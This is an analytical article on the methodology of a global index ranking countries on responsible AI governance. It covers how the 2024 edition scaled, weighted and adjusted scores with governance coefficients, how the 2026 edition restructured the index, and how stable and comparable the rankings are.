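The 2024 report gives no point values and refers readers to the index's website for the full method. Later accounts don't give them either. Kumar and colleagues say only that the team scored answers by "pre-established rules", so it is unclear how many more points a binding law earned than a guideline.

They do say that the team rescaled the points with a minimum-maximum formula, which normally looks like this:

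scaled score = (points − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum) × 100

A country's score depends on what counts as the maximum. Suppose an indicator allows 20 points, the best country has 16 and another has 8. If the maximum is the 20 points available, the second country scores 40. If the maximum is the best result in the survey, the second country scores 50, and its score will fall whenever the leader improves. Kumar and colleagues don't specify which maximum the team used.

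It is also unclear how the index handled missing data. Kumar and colleagues replaced missing values with zeros or with the average for the country's subregion, but they describe this as preparing the data for their own analysis. The two methods can give very different results, since a missing value for a country with high-scoring neighbours could become either a zero or a good score.

### Where the weights came from

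Adeleke and colleagues explain that the core team set the 2024 weights through a "budget allocation exercise". Participants divided 100 points among the three pillars, considering how much each mattered for responsible AI and for policy, and how good its data was. The two government pillars received 80 points in total, and the non-state actors pillar received 20.

This is a sensible way to make a judgement explicit, but the result still depends on what the index's designers thought. Adeleke and colleagues don't report how many people took part or how much they disagreed. An average of 20 points for non-state actors could mean that everyone chose 20, or that half chose 5 and half chose 35.

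The choice of weights affected scores. For example, moving ten percentage points from actions to frameworks would have raised Georgia's score from 17.8 to 19.9, and moving them the other way would have lowered it to 15.8.

The dimensions had weights too, although nobody seems to have chosen them directly. Because all 19 areas count equally, a dimension with more areas has more influence on the overall score:

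| Dimension | Areas | Implicit weight |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI governance | 9 | 47% |
| Human rights and AI | 7 | 37% |
| Responsible AI capacities | 3 | 16% |

Although the index is based on human rights, its human rights dimension counts for only 37 percent of the score. Giving each dimension a third would have been worse, because each of the three capacities areas would then have counted for 11 percent and each governance area for less than 4 percent. The work of competition authorities would have counted three times as much as access to redress.

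Applying these implicit weights to a country's published dimension scores doesn't reproduce its total. Georgia scored 17.20 on human rights, 11.03 on governance and 20.60 on capacities. These scores average 14.8 when weighted by the number of areas and 16.3 when weighted equally, but Georgia's total is 17.83. Kumar and colleagues mention that the dimension scores came from "different aggregation procedures", which probably explains the gap.

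### What went into the coefficients

The team used six series, four from the World Bank and two from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties. The World Bank describes its four as measures of perceptions:

| Series | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of law | World Bank | Confidence in contracts, property rights, police and courts, and the likelihood of crime |
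| Regulatory quality | World Bank | Ability to make and carry out policies that help the private sector develop |
| Government effectiveness | World Bank | Quality of public services, the civil service and policymaking |
| Control of corruption | World Bank | How far people use public power for private gain |
| Freedom of expression and belief | Freedom House | Freedom to speak and to hold beliefs |
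| Associational and organisational rights | Freedom House | Freedom to form groups and organise |

Adams and colleagues don't say which series adjust which pillar, but they do say that the coefficients reflect how effective frameworks and actions are, and how independently non-state actors can operate. The Freedom House series therefore probably adjust the non-state pillar. Rule of law and regulatory quality fit frameworks best, and government effectiveness and control of corruption fit actions, but this matching is a guess.

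According to Kumar and colleagues, the team rescaled the coefficients so that none fell below 0.25. Every country therefore keeps at least a quarter of its original score. Without this minimum, a country at the bottom of the outside ratings could have had a coefficient near zero, which would have reduced its score to almost nothing, whatever its researcher found.

Even with the floor, a country with all three coefficients at 0.25 would score only 25 out of 100 if it had perfect evidence on every indicator. Some countries in the lowest band of the 2024 ranking may therefore be there partly because of their general governance.

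### A worked example

Suppose researchers find identical evidence in two countries, A and B, giving each pillar scores of 60 for frameworks, 50 for actions and 70 for non-state actors. Without coefficients, both would score 58. Country A has fairly good institutions, while Country B has the lowest possible value for all three coefficients.

| Pillar | Before adjustment | A's coefficient | A's adjusted score | B's coefficient | B's adjusted score |
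|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks (40%) | 60 | 0.8 | 48 | 0.25 | 15 |
| Actions (40%) | 50 | 0.7 | 35 | 0.25 | 12.5 |
| Non-state actors (20%) | 70 | 0.9 | 63 | 0.25 | 17.5 |
| **Overall** | **58** | | **45.8** | | **14.5** |

Country B scores less than a third as much as Country A for the same laws, programmes and university research.

The coefficients also affect how much each country's score rises when it does more. If both countries adopt a framework that earns full marks in an area where they had none, their unadjusted framework scores rise by 5.3 points (100 ÷ 19). After the coefficients and the 40 percent weight are applied, Country A gains 1.7 points overall and Country B gains 0.5.

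### Were the coefficients a good idea?

The best reason for the coefficients is that the same law achieves less where courts are weak. A right to challenge an automated decision does little to protect people if judges take ten years to hear the case or take orders from the president. The team had not graded the quality of the frameworks it found, so without a correction a government could have climbed the ranking just by publishing documents. LIRNEasia similarly describes the coefficients as reflecting how effective each pillar is in a particular country.

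Another advantage of multiplying is that a country with good institutions, such as excellent courts, still scores zero if it has no evidence on responsible AI.

The drawback is that the score partly measures general governance. If someone uses the 2024 scores to show that countries with a strong rule of law do better on responsible AI, the result is partly built in, because the formula already includes rule of law. The World Bank series also cover government as a whole, but a country with slow courts may have a very competent data protection regulator. Regulatory quality is an especially awkward choice, because policies that help private companies grow don't necessarily protect people from AI.

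The coefficient creates a different problem for non-state actors, because it reduces the credit for a report criticising police face recognition in a country that jails activists, where publishing one takes more courage. But some supposedly independent groups in such countries answer to the government, and the team wanted to measure whether non-state actors could work freely.

Some adjustment was reasonable, but a fourfold difference is a lot to base on data unrelated to AI. The adjusted score makes more sense as a rough estimate of how well a country's efforts protect people than as a measure of how much its government has done.

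### What replaced them in 2026

The second edition dropped the coefficients and made outside data a separate pillar, Enabling Conditions. Within each of the five dimensions, AI Policy counts for 60 percent, civil society engagement for 10 percent and Enabling Conditions for 30 percent. The five dimensions then count equally, and the penalty for government misuse is applied last. Adeleke and colleagues say the change makes the results easier to interpret, and it does, because readers can now see a country's AI Policy score separately from the state of its courts.

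But adding outside data affects scores very differently from multiplying by it. A country with no AI policies, no civil society activity and a score of 80 for Enabling Conditions would have scored zero under the 2024 method. In 2026 it gets 24 points (0.3 × 80), not far below the world average of roughly 35. Weak institutions also lower a score less than before. A country with 50 on the first two pillars and zero on Enabling Conditions scores 35 in 2026, while a country with 50 on every pillar and the lowest possible coefficients would have scored 12.5 in 2024.

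Only one of the six series behind the old coefficients, rule of law, is among the 15 in the new pillar. The others cover subjects such as cybersecurity, the price of mobile devices and labour rights.

The new structure implicitly gives outside measures less weight when more of them are grouped together. Ethics and Sustainability has only two, so each counts for 3 percent of the total score before any penalty. One of them, the share of a country's electricity that comes from low-carbon sources, counts as much as all of the country's laws and programmes on AI transparency, even though the country may have built its dams long before anyone there used AI. In Trust and Safety, five outside measures share the same 6 percent, so cybersecurity and data protection count for 1.2 percent each.

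A country can also lose points when its civil society becomes more active. In four of the dimensions, researchers record up to six civil society initiatives, and the score depends on the average share of the dimension's subjects that each one covers. Four initiatives that each cover three of four subjects average 0.75. If a fifth group starts a project on one subject, the average falls to 0.65 and the country's score drops.

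The rules for rescaling and missing data are much clearer than in 2024. The team rescales AI Policy scores against the maximum points available, and outside data series against the best and worst results among the countries. When outside data is missing, the team uses an earlier figure from the same source. If there is none, it normally uses the average for countries in the same region and income group.

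Only about 4 percent of the outside data was missing, but the gaps were concentrated in a few countries. Palestine lacked 8 of the 15 measures and Kosovo lacked 7. When auditors recalculated the ranking without the estimates used to fill the gaps, Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda each moved by ten or more positions, so their ranks may depend on how the team estimated the missing data.

### How stable are the 2026 ranks?

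That check was part of a statistical audit of the 2026 edition. The auditors recalculated the ranking in 47 ways, changing how they rescaled the indicators, weighted the pillars and combined the scores. Adeleke and colleagues call the audit independent, but the 2026 report thanks one of the methodology's authors for the statistical review, so the audit may not have been very independent.

Under linear models, which keep the index's structure and use ordinary averages, 65.2 percent of countries moved ten places or fewer, and 32.6 percent moved five or fewer. Judging by the published ranges, a move is the gap between a country's best and worst rank, excluding the most extreme results. Norway stayed first and South Sudan last. Ranks in the middle were much less stable. China, ranked 42nd, ranged from 40th to 72nd, and South Africa, ranked 77th, from 48th to 79th.

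The 65.2 percent figure excludes the test that changed ranks most, in which the auditors used geometric averages. These multiply scores together and so favour countries with similar results across the pillars. With an ordinary average, a high score on one pillar can fully make up for a very low score on another. Adeleke and colleagues defend ordinary averages on the grounds that responsible AI is a new field in which many countries still have zeros. That is a fair reason, but the ranking depends on the choice of average.

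The audit tested the arithmetic, not the researchers' evidence, and its results apply only to 2026. Adams and colleagues mention no similar test in their description of the 2024 scoring, and neither do Adeleke and colleagues in their account of the first edition. A test would have been especially useful in 2024 because the coefficients could change a country's score so much.

### Why the two editions' scores can't be compared

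The Netherlands scored 86.16 in 2024 and 69.5 in 2026, and the United States fell from fifth place to 27th. Between the two editions, the team changed the subjects, points, weights and use of outside data, and added the misuse penalty. Some of each country's drop may reflect worse AI governance, but the overall scores can't show how much. Comparing ranks has the same problem, and only 130 countries were in both editions.

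Adeleke and colleagues therefore compare the evidence instead. For matching subjects, they check whether a country had a framework, what type it was and whether it was enforceable. For initiatives, they check only whether it had any. Where a subject had changed substantially, they reclassified the 2024 evidence under the new definitions.

By this measure, countries in the Global South had frameworks on an average of 2.5 subjects in 2024 and 4.7 in 2026. The Global North average rose from 8.2 to 11.1. These counts leave out a lot of detail, but they don't depend on the weights or coefficients.
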